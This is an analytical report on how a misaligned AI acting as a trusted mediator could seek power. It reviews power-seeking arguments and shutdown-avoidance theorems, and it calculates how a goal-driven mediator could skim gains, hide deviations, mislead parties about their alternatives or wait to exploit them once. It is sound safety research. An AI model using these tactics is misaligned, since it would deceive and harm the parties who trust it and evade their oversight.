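# A misaligned AI as trusted mediator, and how the role could be used to gain power

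## What a mediator is allowed to do, and what makes an AI misaligned

Mediation is a voluntary and private way of settling a dispute. A neutral third party, the mediator, helps the people or organisations in conflict (the parties) reach their own agreement but, unlike a judge, cannot impose one. Most mediators are human, but language models have begun to help them with summaries, proposals and draft agreements, and some researchers and organisations would like AI systems to do much more of the work. This report is about a misaligned AI mediator, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. How much damage it could do depends on what a mediator is allowed to do.

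### Three privileges

Suppose a supplier delivers machine parts four months late, and the manufacturer that ordered them withholds a $2 million payment. Before going to court, the two firms hire a mediator, who meets each of them alone. The supplier admits that it has a bank loan due soon and would accept $1.1 million now rather than go through a lawsuit. The manufacturer admits that its lawyers think its case is weak and that it would pay up to $1.6 million to settle. Each firm has now disclosed its limit, the worst terms it would accept. The lawsuit is their outside option, what they get if there is no agreement. Both firms would prefer any payment between $1.1 million and $1.6 million to the lawsuit, and this range is the room for agreement. Only the mediator knows the range. A week later the mediator proposes $1.5 million in two instalments, and both firms sign.

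The mediator in this story has three privileges: it hears every side's private information, it shapes the terms, and all sides trust it.

Mediators routinely hold private meetings, called caucuses. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and 13 described using caucuses. In these meetings, parties will say things they would not say in front of an opponent, and the mediator can press them with questions such as "Could you actually pay this?"

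Both firms would have signed at $1.2 million, just as they did at $1.5 million. The choice between those figures moved $300,000 from one firm to the other, and neither firm could have known this from what it saw. A mediator also influences which issue comes up first, what each side learns about the other and how a clause is worded. Human mediators disagree about how far to go. Of the 21 whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, many leave solutions to the parties, while business and small-claims mediators are more directive. Eleven of the 21 draft written agreements that a court can later make binding. One mediator recalled a case in which the parties anchored on a settlement figure suggested by an AI tool, and progress stalled. A suggestion can therefore influence the parties even when they are free to ignore it.

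The other two privileges depend on trust, which the parties can withdraw at any moment. A school mediator told the same researchers about a junior colleague who slipped into Spanish slang with one group of students and began judging what they had said and done. The other group walked away and the mediation stalled.

### Other roles an AI could hold

An AI system could take part in the same dispute without being the mediator. It could advise one firm, negotiate for it, or belong to an outsider who has stolen both firms' files.

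| Role | Private information | Influence on the terms | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | From both sides, volunteered | Proposes and drafts for both | Both sides |
| Adviser to one party | From its client only | Only through its client | Its client |
| Negotiator for one party | From its client only | Makes and answers offers | Its client; the opponent expects bias |
| Outsider with stolen data | Possibly from both sides | No seat at the table | Nobody |

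The adviser lacks the other side's secrets and trust, and can influence the terms only by persuading its client. The negotiator shapes the terms directly, but its opponent is on guard. Among humans, people are similarly wary of the lawyers who represent each party. Several of the interviewed mediators complained of lawyers who obstruct a settlement, sometimes because they earn more the longer a dispute lasts. One business mediator deals with this by speaking directly to the chief executive and the finance director. Everyone in the room knows whom a lawyer works for and can discount what the lawyer says, but nobody does this with a mediator they believe to be neutral.

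The outsider may know as much as the mediator, but it can't ask the firms follow-up questions or give them both a draft that they will read in good faith. It can sell the files or blackmail someone, but either would reveal that an enemy exists.

Negotiators and advisers can have more authority or information than a mediator. A negotiator may have authority to bind its client, which an ordinary mediator never has, and an adviser may learn far more about one firm's business over the years than a mediator learns in a week.

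### Misalignment, error and corruption

Suppose the mediator had told both firms it would aim for the middle of the range both would accept. The middle is $1.35 million, so the supplier received $150,000 too much. At least three faults could explain this.

An AI mediator could propose a figure that unfairly favours the supplier for any of three reasons, and only the third is misalignment. The system may have made an honest error, such as misreading a schedule of damages. The company that runs the service may be corrupt and have instructed the system to favour the supplier, a regular customer. Or the system may have had proper instructions and read every document correctly, but favoured the supplier in pursuit of another goal, such as a promise from the supplier to send it all future disputes.

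Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes misalignment from error by counting behaviour as misaligned when it is unintended and arises from problems with the system's objectives. Misaligned behaviour typically looks competent, like an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, instead bases the distinction on what the system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, whereas a system that makes a mistake does not know what its output will lead to.

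The corrupt operator fits less neatly into that scheme. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. That covers a mediation company that abuses a model it has licensed, but not a developer that runs the service itself and rigs it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that deliberate misuse also needs a fairly well-aligned system, because an operator cannot carry out a plan through an AI that does not reliably follow instructions. Better alignment with the operator therefore protects the two firms from the system's own goals, but may also make the system more useful to a dishonest operator.

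Real cases will be harder to classify. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that a mediation agent priced per agreement may come to favour whichever party can decide fastest, because that closes cases. If the operator wants this, it is corruption, or at least a bad business model. If the operator wanted fair settlements and training produced a preference for quick ones, it is mild misalignment. Because the parties want opposite things, almost any settlement disappoints one of them, so disappointment alone cannot be the test for misalignment. A useful test is whether the parties and the operator would all object to the mediator's goal if they knew of it.

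### Why a misaligned system might seek power

A misaligned mediator could have a harmless obsession. The more worrying possibility is that it seeks power: that it acts to gain resources, influence or freedom from correction, because these help with almost any goal. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones goes by the name of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith builds it into an argument with six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

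1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building them so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would seek it and still look attractive to deploy.
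4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with large effects (his yardstick is more than $1 trillion of damage).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He put the chance of the whole chain at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later, while calling the estimate highly unstable.

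In his view, power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so a system that plans well and has a problematic objective will usually have some reason to acquire it. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek. The agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden or finding the hiders. He grants that the environment was very simple. His list of ways a system might seek power includes hacking and copying itself. It also includes less obvious behaviour that is close to a mediator's daily work, such as misleading people about the system's goals, gaining unauthorised channels of influence and increasing human reliance on the system.

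Mediation can cause harm even if premises 5 and 6 of Carlsmith's argument are false. Misalignment also doesn't always involve seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI grid controller that wrongly sends electricity to one town and not another during storms, but does not try to keep control of the grid.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument skips a step. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that often appear together. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* adds that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money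 would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known result is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It treats an agent as moving between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and defines the power of a state s as

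Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of the state itself and V(s) is the best total reward the agent can collect starting from it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues then consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one state allows all the futures that another does, up to relabelling, and others as well, it has at least as much power under most of the shuffles. Because shutdown leads only to more shutdown, the best policy avoids it under most shuffles.

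Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes what follows from it. He argues that avoiding shutdown falls well short of disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture to connect the two. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would make the danger easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead see all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

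Thorstad's deepest complaint is about the way the theorem shuffles values among outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers yields a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Training selects an AI system's goals, if imperfectly, and a count of all possible goals doesn't account for that selection. His objection seems right to me as far as the theorem goes, and it shifts the dispute to how well training selects goals.

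### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Developers can reward the wrong thing, and a goal learned in training can carry over badly to new situations, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys began hoarding the keys. In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment a catastrophe would require. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the correct moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about a hypothetical may not match what it does when it has tools and a task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to experiments in which models tried to disable oversight, but say it is uncertain how to interpret them. They consider the argument from instrumental convergence credible but not yet established.

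In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence. He defines power as the ability to bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes, and proves that, on several versions of that definition, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. He also proves that many pairs of options have no ranking by power that holds for agents in general. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that only wants one particular outcome gets 1/3 from the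 first and 1/2 from the second, so it chooses the second. Tarsney argues that predictions based on power alone are firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and weaker in a world of many competing actors.

The most recent paper, *The Veto Variable* (2026), answers another sceptic, Dmitri Gallow, who holds that randomly selected desires produce only a bias towards certain choices, not a guarantee. The paper replies that the argument does not need random selection, because any goal that requires the system to keep running for some time becomes harder to achieve if the system is shut down early. It concedes that this shows the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so does not predict behaviour. Both sides can accept that many goals would give an AI some reason to seek power, but they disagree about how often that reason would outweigh others.

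For a mediator, the size of the incentive to seek power matters, and a contract dispute does not offer near-absolute power. Carlsmith, who admits in a later essay that he had left instrumental convergence too vague, gives a more practical way to think about it. First, a system must be able to plan and to stick to its plans. Second, it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful, which a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task does not. Third, its best option for going rogue must look better to it than its best option for behaving, given the likely gain, how likely and how bad failure would be, and any reluctance about the steps involved. His example is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system.

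Nobody has shown that any AI mediator meets these conditions, and any claim about what a misaligned one could do depends on some system meeting them or being misaligned in a milder way. But a mediator's calculation would differ from the employee's. She has to break into something, whereas the parties bring a mediator their secrets and wait for its draft. Thorstad's bank robber has to overcome strong scruples for one large gain, while a mediator could tilt a figure by a few per cent within a range that both sides have already accepted. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could have chosen the toppings alone. Firms that sign whatever a trusted mediator proposes, within their limits, give it that kind of power, and a system that mediates thousands of disputes would have it in each one.

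## A mediator that acts for both parties in the Prisoner's Dilemma

An ordinary mediator can only propose terms. Game theorists have studied a stronger kind that makes the parties' choices for them if they agree, which is called delegation. These models give every payoff a number, so we can calculate how much the parties gain by trusting the mediator, and how much of that gain a mediator with its own goals could take before the parties would do better to leave.

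The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two firms promise to send each other research data every month. Each can cooperate by sending good data or defect by sending junk, and neither knows what the other has sent until it arrives. If both cooperate, each gains 3. If both defect, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, it gains 0 and the defector gains 5. Each firm gains more by defecting whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both firms defect and gain 1, although both would prefer 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

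### A rule that depends on who delegated

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, let each player in such games choose to have a mediator act for it. The mediator acts only for the players who ask, and its actions can depend on who has asked. As Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) restate the definition in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a mediator consists of a set of messages Mᵢ that each player i may send and a rule c_C for every group C of players who send one. The rule turns the group's messages into actions for all its members, possibly at random. In the simplest version, the only possible message is a request to act, and this version can produce every equilibrium that any mediator can.

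Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, gives the rule that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both firms delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that one. With the payoffs above, the firms now face this game, in which the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
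| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too. If A defects instead, the mediator defects for B and A gets 1. If A cooperates on its own, it gets 0. So A should delegate when B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. If B doesn't delegate, A gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting, which is 1 if B defects and 5 if B cooperates. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when B delegates.

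The equilibrium depends on what the mediator does when only one player delegates. If it always cooperated for any player who delegated, A could defect without delegating and get a payoff of 5, leaving B worse off, and B would soon stop delegating.

"Strong" in the title of the 2009 paper means that no group of players could all gain by changing their choices together. Mutual delegation meets this condition because no combination of choices gives both firms more than 3, whereas mutual defection does not, since both firms would gain by switching to cooperation. Tennenholtz reports that mediators can achieve this stability, along with the highest total payoff, in a large class of games in which all players have the same options and payoffs.

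The mediator succeeds because it acts on the parties' behalf. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a third party that only recommends actions cannot solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting still gives each player a higher payoff whatever the third party recommends. The paper gives car navigation as an everyday example of delegation. Drivers who let the system choose their route can be directed as a group, while other drivers choose their own routes.

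The model assumes that the mediator has no goals and only follows a rule. It also assumes that both firms know the rule before they decide, and that the mediator cannot depart from it. Tennenholtz's mediator cannot force anyone to use it, but anyone who does can be certain that it will follow the rule.

### A mediator that learns its rule

In games that last many rounds, the best rule may be unknown in advance. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The players were also learning agents, each trained to increase its own payoff. The mediator's reward was the total payoff of the agents that had delegated to it.

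When Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator only to maximise that sum, agents sometimes chose not to delegate, either because its objective differed from theirs or because they could do better by exploiting the agents that had delegated. The researchers solved this by adding training constraints that accounted for what each agent stood to gain by delegating. They also varied how often agents could start or stop delegating. With a commitment window of k, an agent could do so only every k rounds, and longer windows gave the mediator more power to raise the total.

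Ivanov and colleagues rewarded the mediator for the parties' welfare. They did not test any other reward, but the training procedure does not depend on that choice. With a different reward, constraints of this kind would push the mediator to leave the agents just enough benefit to keep them delegating and to use its remaining freedom for its own purposes.

### Language models and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues say they were the first to give language models a mediator. They tested six models, all released in 2024 or 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models played every possible match-up three times, making more than 50,000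 decisions in total.

In the games with mediation, each model first proposed a mediator by stating what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegators. The models then voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal became public before anyone chose whether to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues compared this with repeated play against the same partner, with two kinds of reputation system, and with contracts, under which players agree to pay each other depending on what they do. They rescaled the results so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates.

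| Mechanism | Average score | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with longer histories | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with shorter histories | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best. After 1,000 steps with mediation available, the population cooperated perfectly because users had left the models that handled mediation badly, without any model having learned. GPT-4o had scored only 0.243 under mediation, against 0.868 for Gemini with reasoning, because it often failed to delegate when delegating would have given it a higher payoff.

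Some of the mediators the models designed were unsound. Delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80 to 89 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about trusting a business partner with an investment, and less often in the other two games. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde warns that the ranking compares particular implementations and might change with others. Still, the large gap between 0.072 and 0.695 is good evidence that self-interested language models will hand their decisions to a mediator when they can see that doing so benefits them.

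### Agents that vote on a mediator's design

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) moved from small games to a simulated market. Eighteen agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They traded by barter, and an agent could cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 traders programmed to always cheat.

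In one version of the market, the agents proposed and voted on designs for a mediator at the start. Each design specified what the mediator would do if both sides of a trade delegated to it, and what it would do if only one did. It could carry out the trade on the agreed terms, split the difference, or cancel. If both sides delegated, neither could cheat. The honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points each over the whole run, against 1,209 in a market with communication alone, and the mediator handled 57.8 per cent of trades. Contracts, the most successful mechanism in CoopEval, did worse here than communication alone, at 1,130. Ng and Shen attribute this to the number of steps needed to agree on a contract.

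They then replaced the programmed cheats with saboteurs that also ran on a language model, and rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times. The most damaging version lowered the honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent. Ng and Shen conclude that attacks weaken mediation but do not defeat it. This evidence is weak, because they ran each condition only once, and the first version of the saboteurs raised the honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent. They suggest that these saboteurs gave the honest agents more trading opportunities, but chance may explain much of both the rise and the fall.

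The saboteurs had instructions to attack the mediator itself by proposing and voting for designs that force trades through, and voting against designs that cancel a trade when only one side has delegated. However, the agents voted at the start of the session and the saboteurs began to arrive in round 51, so this instruction may have had no effect. The mediator remained a neutral piece of the simulation's code with no goals of its own, as it was in CoopEval. Tewolde lists deceptive and exploitative adversaries among the problems his group is now studying.

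### What a mediator with goals could take

Now suppose the mediator does have a goal. It favours a competitor that gains whenever the two firms send each other junk. The payoff calculations from here on are this report's own and describe the model, not any observed system.

The mediator still defects for a lone delegator. When both firms delegate, however, it cooperates for both in only a quarter of the rounds and defects for both in the rest. Each firm then averages

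¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5

A firm that leaves on its own gets 1, because the mediator will defect for the firm that stays. If both firms stay and the mediator cooperates in a share q of the rounds, each firm averages 1 + 2q. This is more than 1 for any q above zero, so each firm does better to stay, even if it knows exactly what the mediator is doing. An honest mediator would deliver 3, so each firm loses 2(1 − q). The mediator can bring this loss as close as it likes to 2, which is the entire gain from honest mediation (3 − 1).

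A bad mediator can therefore take the most from the parties who benefit most from having a mediator. If two firms could each get a payoff of 2.9 without one, a mediator could take almost nothing from them before they stopped using it.

The mediator may instead favour one of the firms. Suppose it defects for A and cooperates for B in a share p of the rounds, and cooperates for both in the rest. A averages 3 + 2p and B averages 3 − 3p. B is better off staying as long as 3 − 3p is more than 1, that is, as long as p is below two thirds. At p = 0.6, A gets 4.2 and B gets 1.2. Together they earn 5.4 instead of 6, but A has a good reason to defend the mediator against B's complaints.

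Similarly, CoopEval (Tewolde et al.) proves that a mediator can make an outcome stable if every player strictly prefers it to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. That outcome need not be the best one available. In the paper's Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one takes profit from the other. Without a mediator, both charge $2 and earn 2 each. With one, they could both charge $5 and earn 5 each. But the outcome is also stable if the mediator sets both prices at $3, so that the sellers earn only 3 each, and punishes a seller who refuses to delegate by setting the other's price at $2. Simulated selection would not remove such a mediator, since agents that delegate to it still earn more than agents that refuse.

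All of this holds while the mediator's rule is public and binding. If the firms cannot see the rule, then when both delegate, the mediator can defect for both and tell each that the other stayed out. Each firm earns 1 and sees exactly what an honest mediator would have shown it if the other had stayed out and defected. This is an undetectable deviation, a departure from the rules that no single party could notice from what it sees. The firms would discover it if they compared what they were told, but each now believes that the other has been cheating. Cryptography can sometimes replace the mediator and remove this opportunity.

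These figures are limits and do not predict what parties would tolerate. People walk away from deals they find insulting, even when accepting would leave them better off, and GPT-4o often refused mediation that would have helped it. A mediator trying to stay in use would probably leave a wide margin above 1.

### How far voluntary delegation protects the parties

Nobody has to delegate to the mediator. Ivanov and colleagues build their approach on each agent's freedom to refuse whenever it expects to do better alone. If a firm knows that it can get a payoff of 1 by itself, it will not knowingly accept less, whatever the mediator's goals are. A misaligned mediator can therefore waste or divert the gains from cooperation, but it cannot keep a well-informed party below the payoff that party could get alone.

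If a second, honest mediator offers its services, the firms could both move to it and earn 3. But if only A moves, each mediator has a lone delegator and defects for it, so both firms get 1, which is less than the 1.5 A would have earned by staying. Each firm therefore needs to know that the other will move too. Staying with the bad mediator is an equilibrium, but not a strong one in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense, because the two firms would both gain by moving together. The vote in CoopEval solves this problem for the models. Tewolde and colleagues had the vote pick a single winner because they expected agents to struggle to coordinate if several similar mediators were available at once. In a vote on public plans, agents could also see that a mediator cooperates only a quarter of the time, and any of them could propose a better one. Firms that can communicate only through the mediator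 have no such vote.

The freedom to leave also protects a party less when it can leave only at intervals. If firms commit for ten rounds at a time, a mediator that breaks its own rule can give one firm a payoff of 0 ten times before that firm can leave. A mediator that plans to exploit its position once, for a large gain, has a strong incentive to behave perfectly until then.

Voluntary delegation also does not help third parties. Tewolde and colleagues note that cooperation can be collusion that harms others. A mediator could give both firms their full payoff of 3 every month and still use its influence over them to harm a customer or a competitor.

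The main weakness of the reply is that parties compare the mediator's offer with what they believe their outside option is worth. The model's table gives that value, but real parties have to estimate it. The manufacturer in the previous section would pay up to $1.6 million to avoid a lawsuit because its lawyers thought its case was weak. If the mediator persuades it that the case is even weaker, it might agree to pay $1.7 million. It would sign voluntarily, but by its lawyers' original estimate it would be $100,000 worse off than if it had walked out. Asking parties hard questions about their alternatives is a normal part of a mediator's job, so the conversation would not look suspicious.

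The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose B wrongly believes that it would average only 0.5 without the mediator. The mediator can then exploit B in 80 per cent of the rounds, which leaves B with 0.6 and gives A 4.6. B stays, although it would get 1 by leaving. The mediator can now lower B's payoff by as much as B believes it gains from mediation, which is 2.5, and it can increase that believed gain through what it tells B.

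Economists have a theory of how someone with better information can steer others by choosing what to tell them, called information design. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat it as a form of mediation. In their example, a platform knows what its users want, a number θ, while N companies building AI agents for the platform do not. Each company wants its agent's setting to be as close to θ as possible. The platform wants the average setting to follow θ, but it also wants the agents to differ from one another. Its best policy is to send each company a recommendation equal to

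(1/(2ρ) + 1/(2N)) × θ + noise

where ρ measures how much the platform values variety, and the noise is arranged to cancel out across the companies. Every company does best to follow its recommendation, because it has nothing better to go on. With ten companies and ρ = 1, the formula leaves each with an average squared error of 0.45. It would be 1 if the platform told them nothing and 0 if it told them everything. As with the mediator that delivers 1.5, the companies gain by taking part, and the platform withholds the rest of the possible gain for a purpose of its own.

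The platform in this example does not lie. Its policy is public, and the companies interpret its recommendations correctly. Madmon and Tennenholtz allow the mediator to pursue social welfare or another objective that suits it. They answer objections about innovation and fairness, but not the objection that a mediator might hide its objective. Such a mediator could mislead the parties, but if they suspected this, they would stop believing it and it would lose its influence.

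Misleading messages may have reduced honest trade in Ng and Shen's market. Their most damaging saboteurs sent 1,099 private messages intended to make honest traders distrust each other. A typical message mentioned a real trade, which the recipient could check, and added a claim that nobody could check, such as that the partner was saving its best offers for someone else. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, 28.5 per cent fewer than the 1,912 in the run that used programmed cheats. This was a single run, and the saboteurs also flooded the market with false offers, so the messages may not account for the whole difference. But the messages made honest traders look like worse partners than they were, and an agent that expects its partners to cheat has more reason to delegate to a mediator. A mediator would be better placed than the saboteurs to send such messages,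 because both sides already trust it and know that it has heard from the other side in private.

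## A broker who knows both sides' limits, in theory and at ITG and Google

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each firm knows what every outcome is worth to both of them. Parties to a real negotiation usually hide this from each other and may tell only the mediator. In a simple economic model of a sale, we can calculate what that knowledge is worth to a middleman, depending on whether the parties guard their limits, confide them, or have grown suspicious. The stockbroker ITG held a similar position because it could see its clients' orders. So has Google, which runs the leading exchange for website advertising space and supplies tools to the people who buy and sell there.

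### Sales that never happen

A factory has a used machine to sell, and one other firm may want it. The seller's limit is c, the lowest price it would accept, and the buyer's is v, the highest it would pay. Each firm knows only its own limit and considers the other's equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) use this case in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* to illustrate a general theorem about bargaining.

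If v is higher than c, a sale at any price in between creates a gain equal to the gap, g = v − c. Small gaps are more common than large ones, since many pairs of limits lie close together but only a buyer at 1 and a seller at 0 are a full unit apart. The probability density of a gap g is 1 − g. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain per meeting would be

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

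or $16,667. The average includes the half of all meetings in which the seller's limit is above the buyer's and there is nothing to gain.

The parties will not get all of this, because each can do better by hiding its limit. Suppose both write down a price in secret and, if the buyer's figure is higher, trade at the average of the two. If both were honest, a seller whose limit is 0.4 and a buyer whose limit is 0.6 would trade at 0.5. But a buyer who writes a lower figure pays less, and a seller who writes a higher one receives more. Chatterjee and Samuelson, whose work Myerson and Satterthwaite build on, found an equilibrium in which a seller with limit c writes (2/3)c + 1/4 and a buyer with limit v writes (2/3)v + 1/12. The seller then asks for 0.517, the buyer offers 0.483, and a sale that would have helped both falls through. In this equilibrium, the parties trade only if the buyer's limit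 exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure achieves a higher average gain in this case. To cover every possible procedure, they used the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any way of bargaining, a coordinator could ask both parties for their limits in confidence, work out what each would have done, and carry out the result. Neither party would gain by lying, because the coordinator already follows each party's own best strategy. So it is enough to study procedures in which both parties report their limits and each does best by being honest.

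Honesty has to pay, however, and the money can come only from the gains on the sale. A buyer at 0.8 who could pass for a buyer at 0.6 will tell the truth only if the procedure leaves it enough profit to make the lie unattractive, and the same goes for the seller. When the gap is small, there is too little gain to reward both. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the gap must average at least 1/2 across the sales that go through, whereas it averages only 1/3 across all worthwhile sales. Some sales with small gaps therefore have to be lost. Dropping those below 1/4 brings the average to exactly 1/2 and leaves a gain per meeting of

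∫ g(1 − g) dg, from 1/4 to 1, = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64

or $14,063, about 16 per cent less than the full amount. An outsider could make up the difference with a subsidy, but it would have to average at least 1/6, as much as the machine sales could ever produce. The result holds for any two ranges of limits that overlap, as long as the limits are independent and every value in each range is possible. An honest mediator can't get round it merely by being honest, because the parties also have reasons to mislead the mediator.

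### What a broker can take

Now suppose the two firms can trade only through a broker, who pays the seller one price, charges the buyer another and keeps the difference. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024), a paper on this arrangement, mentions regulation, privacy and lack of time as reasons why buyers and sellers in finance and property may be unable to deal directly.

If the parties guard their limits, the broker needs a rule that makes honesty worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite derive the most profitable one. The broker asks the buyer to pay c + 1/2 and offers the seller v − 1/2, and the sale goes ahead if both accept, which happens when the gap is at least 1/2. A party's own report has no effect on its price. It affects only whether there is a sale, so a false report can lose a good sale or force a bad one. With a seller at 0.2 and a buyer at 0.8, the buyer pays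 0.7, the seller receives 0.3 and the broker keeps 0.4. In general the broker keeps 1 − g, which over all meetings averages

∫ (1 − g)² dg, from 1/2 to 1, = 1/24

or $4,167. The two parties together gain another 1/24.

Suppose instead that both parties trust the broker and tell it their true limits, as the supplier and the manufacturer told their mediator. The broker can then pay the seller exactly c, charge the buyer exactly v and keep the whole gap on every worthwhile sale. It would earn 1/6 on average, four times what it earns without that trust, and the parties would gain nothing from the trade.

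The broker's average profit on a completed sale is 1/3 whether or not the parties trust it, but a trusted broker completes a sale in half of all meetings and a distrusted one in only an eighth. When the parties hide their limits, the broker has to turn away three quarters of the worthwhile sales, because offering those pairs good terms would tempt everyone else to pretend to be one of them.

### What happens when the parties expect it

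A buyer who is honest with this broker pays its full limit and gains nothing. Once the buyer realises this, it should report only half its limit. With v = 0.8, a report of 0.4 secures a sale with the 40 per cent of sellers whose limits are below 0.4 and gains the buyer 0.4 each time, an average of 0.16, and no other report does better. If the seller keeps reporting its true limit, the broker's take falls from 1/6 to 1/24, so the broker loses everything it had gained from trust even though only one party has become suspicious.

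When both are suspicious, each also allows for the other's caution. In equilibrium, a buyer with any chance of a sale reports v/2 + 1/6 and a seller with any chance of one reports c/2 + 1/3. They trade only if the gap exceeds 1/3, and the broker averages 2/81. Neither calculation is in Myerson and Satterthwaite's paper, but both follow from its assumptions. In dollars, the four cases compare as follows:

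| Parties and middleman | Smallest gap that leads to a sale | Middleman's average take | Parties' average gain, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded parties, best procedure, no profit taken | 1/4 | $0 | $14,063 |
| Guarded parties, profit-seeking broker bound by its rule | 1/2 | $4,167 | $4,167 |
| Trusting parties, broker that takes everything | 0 | $16,667 | $0 |
| Suspicious parties, broker that takes everything | 1/3 | $2,469 | $9,877 |

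If everyone expects a broker to take everything, it earns less than a broker that has bound itself to a rule, and about a seventh of what it would earn if people trusted it. A dishonest broker therefore has a strong reason to protect its reputation.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for mediation. First, the broker stands between the parties, so neither sees what the other paid. Both sides of a mediated settlement normally sign the same figure, so an ordinary mediator cannot keep the difference, although it can move the figure towards one side in return for a favour. Second, the parties have no way round the broker. If they could bargain directly, they would share up to 9/64 without the broker and would refuse the profit-seeking broker's rule. A middleman can therefore take much only if the parties are unaware of what it is doing or have nowhere else to go. ITG relied on the parties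 being unaware, and Google relied mainly on their having nowhere else to go.

### Cheating that no single bidder can see

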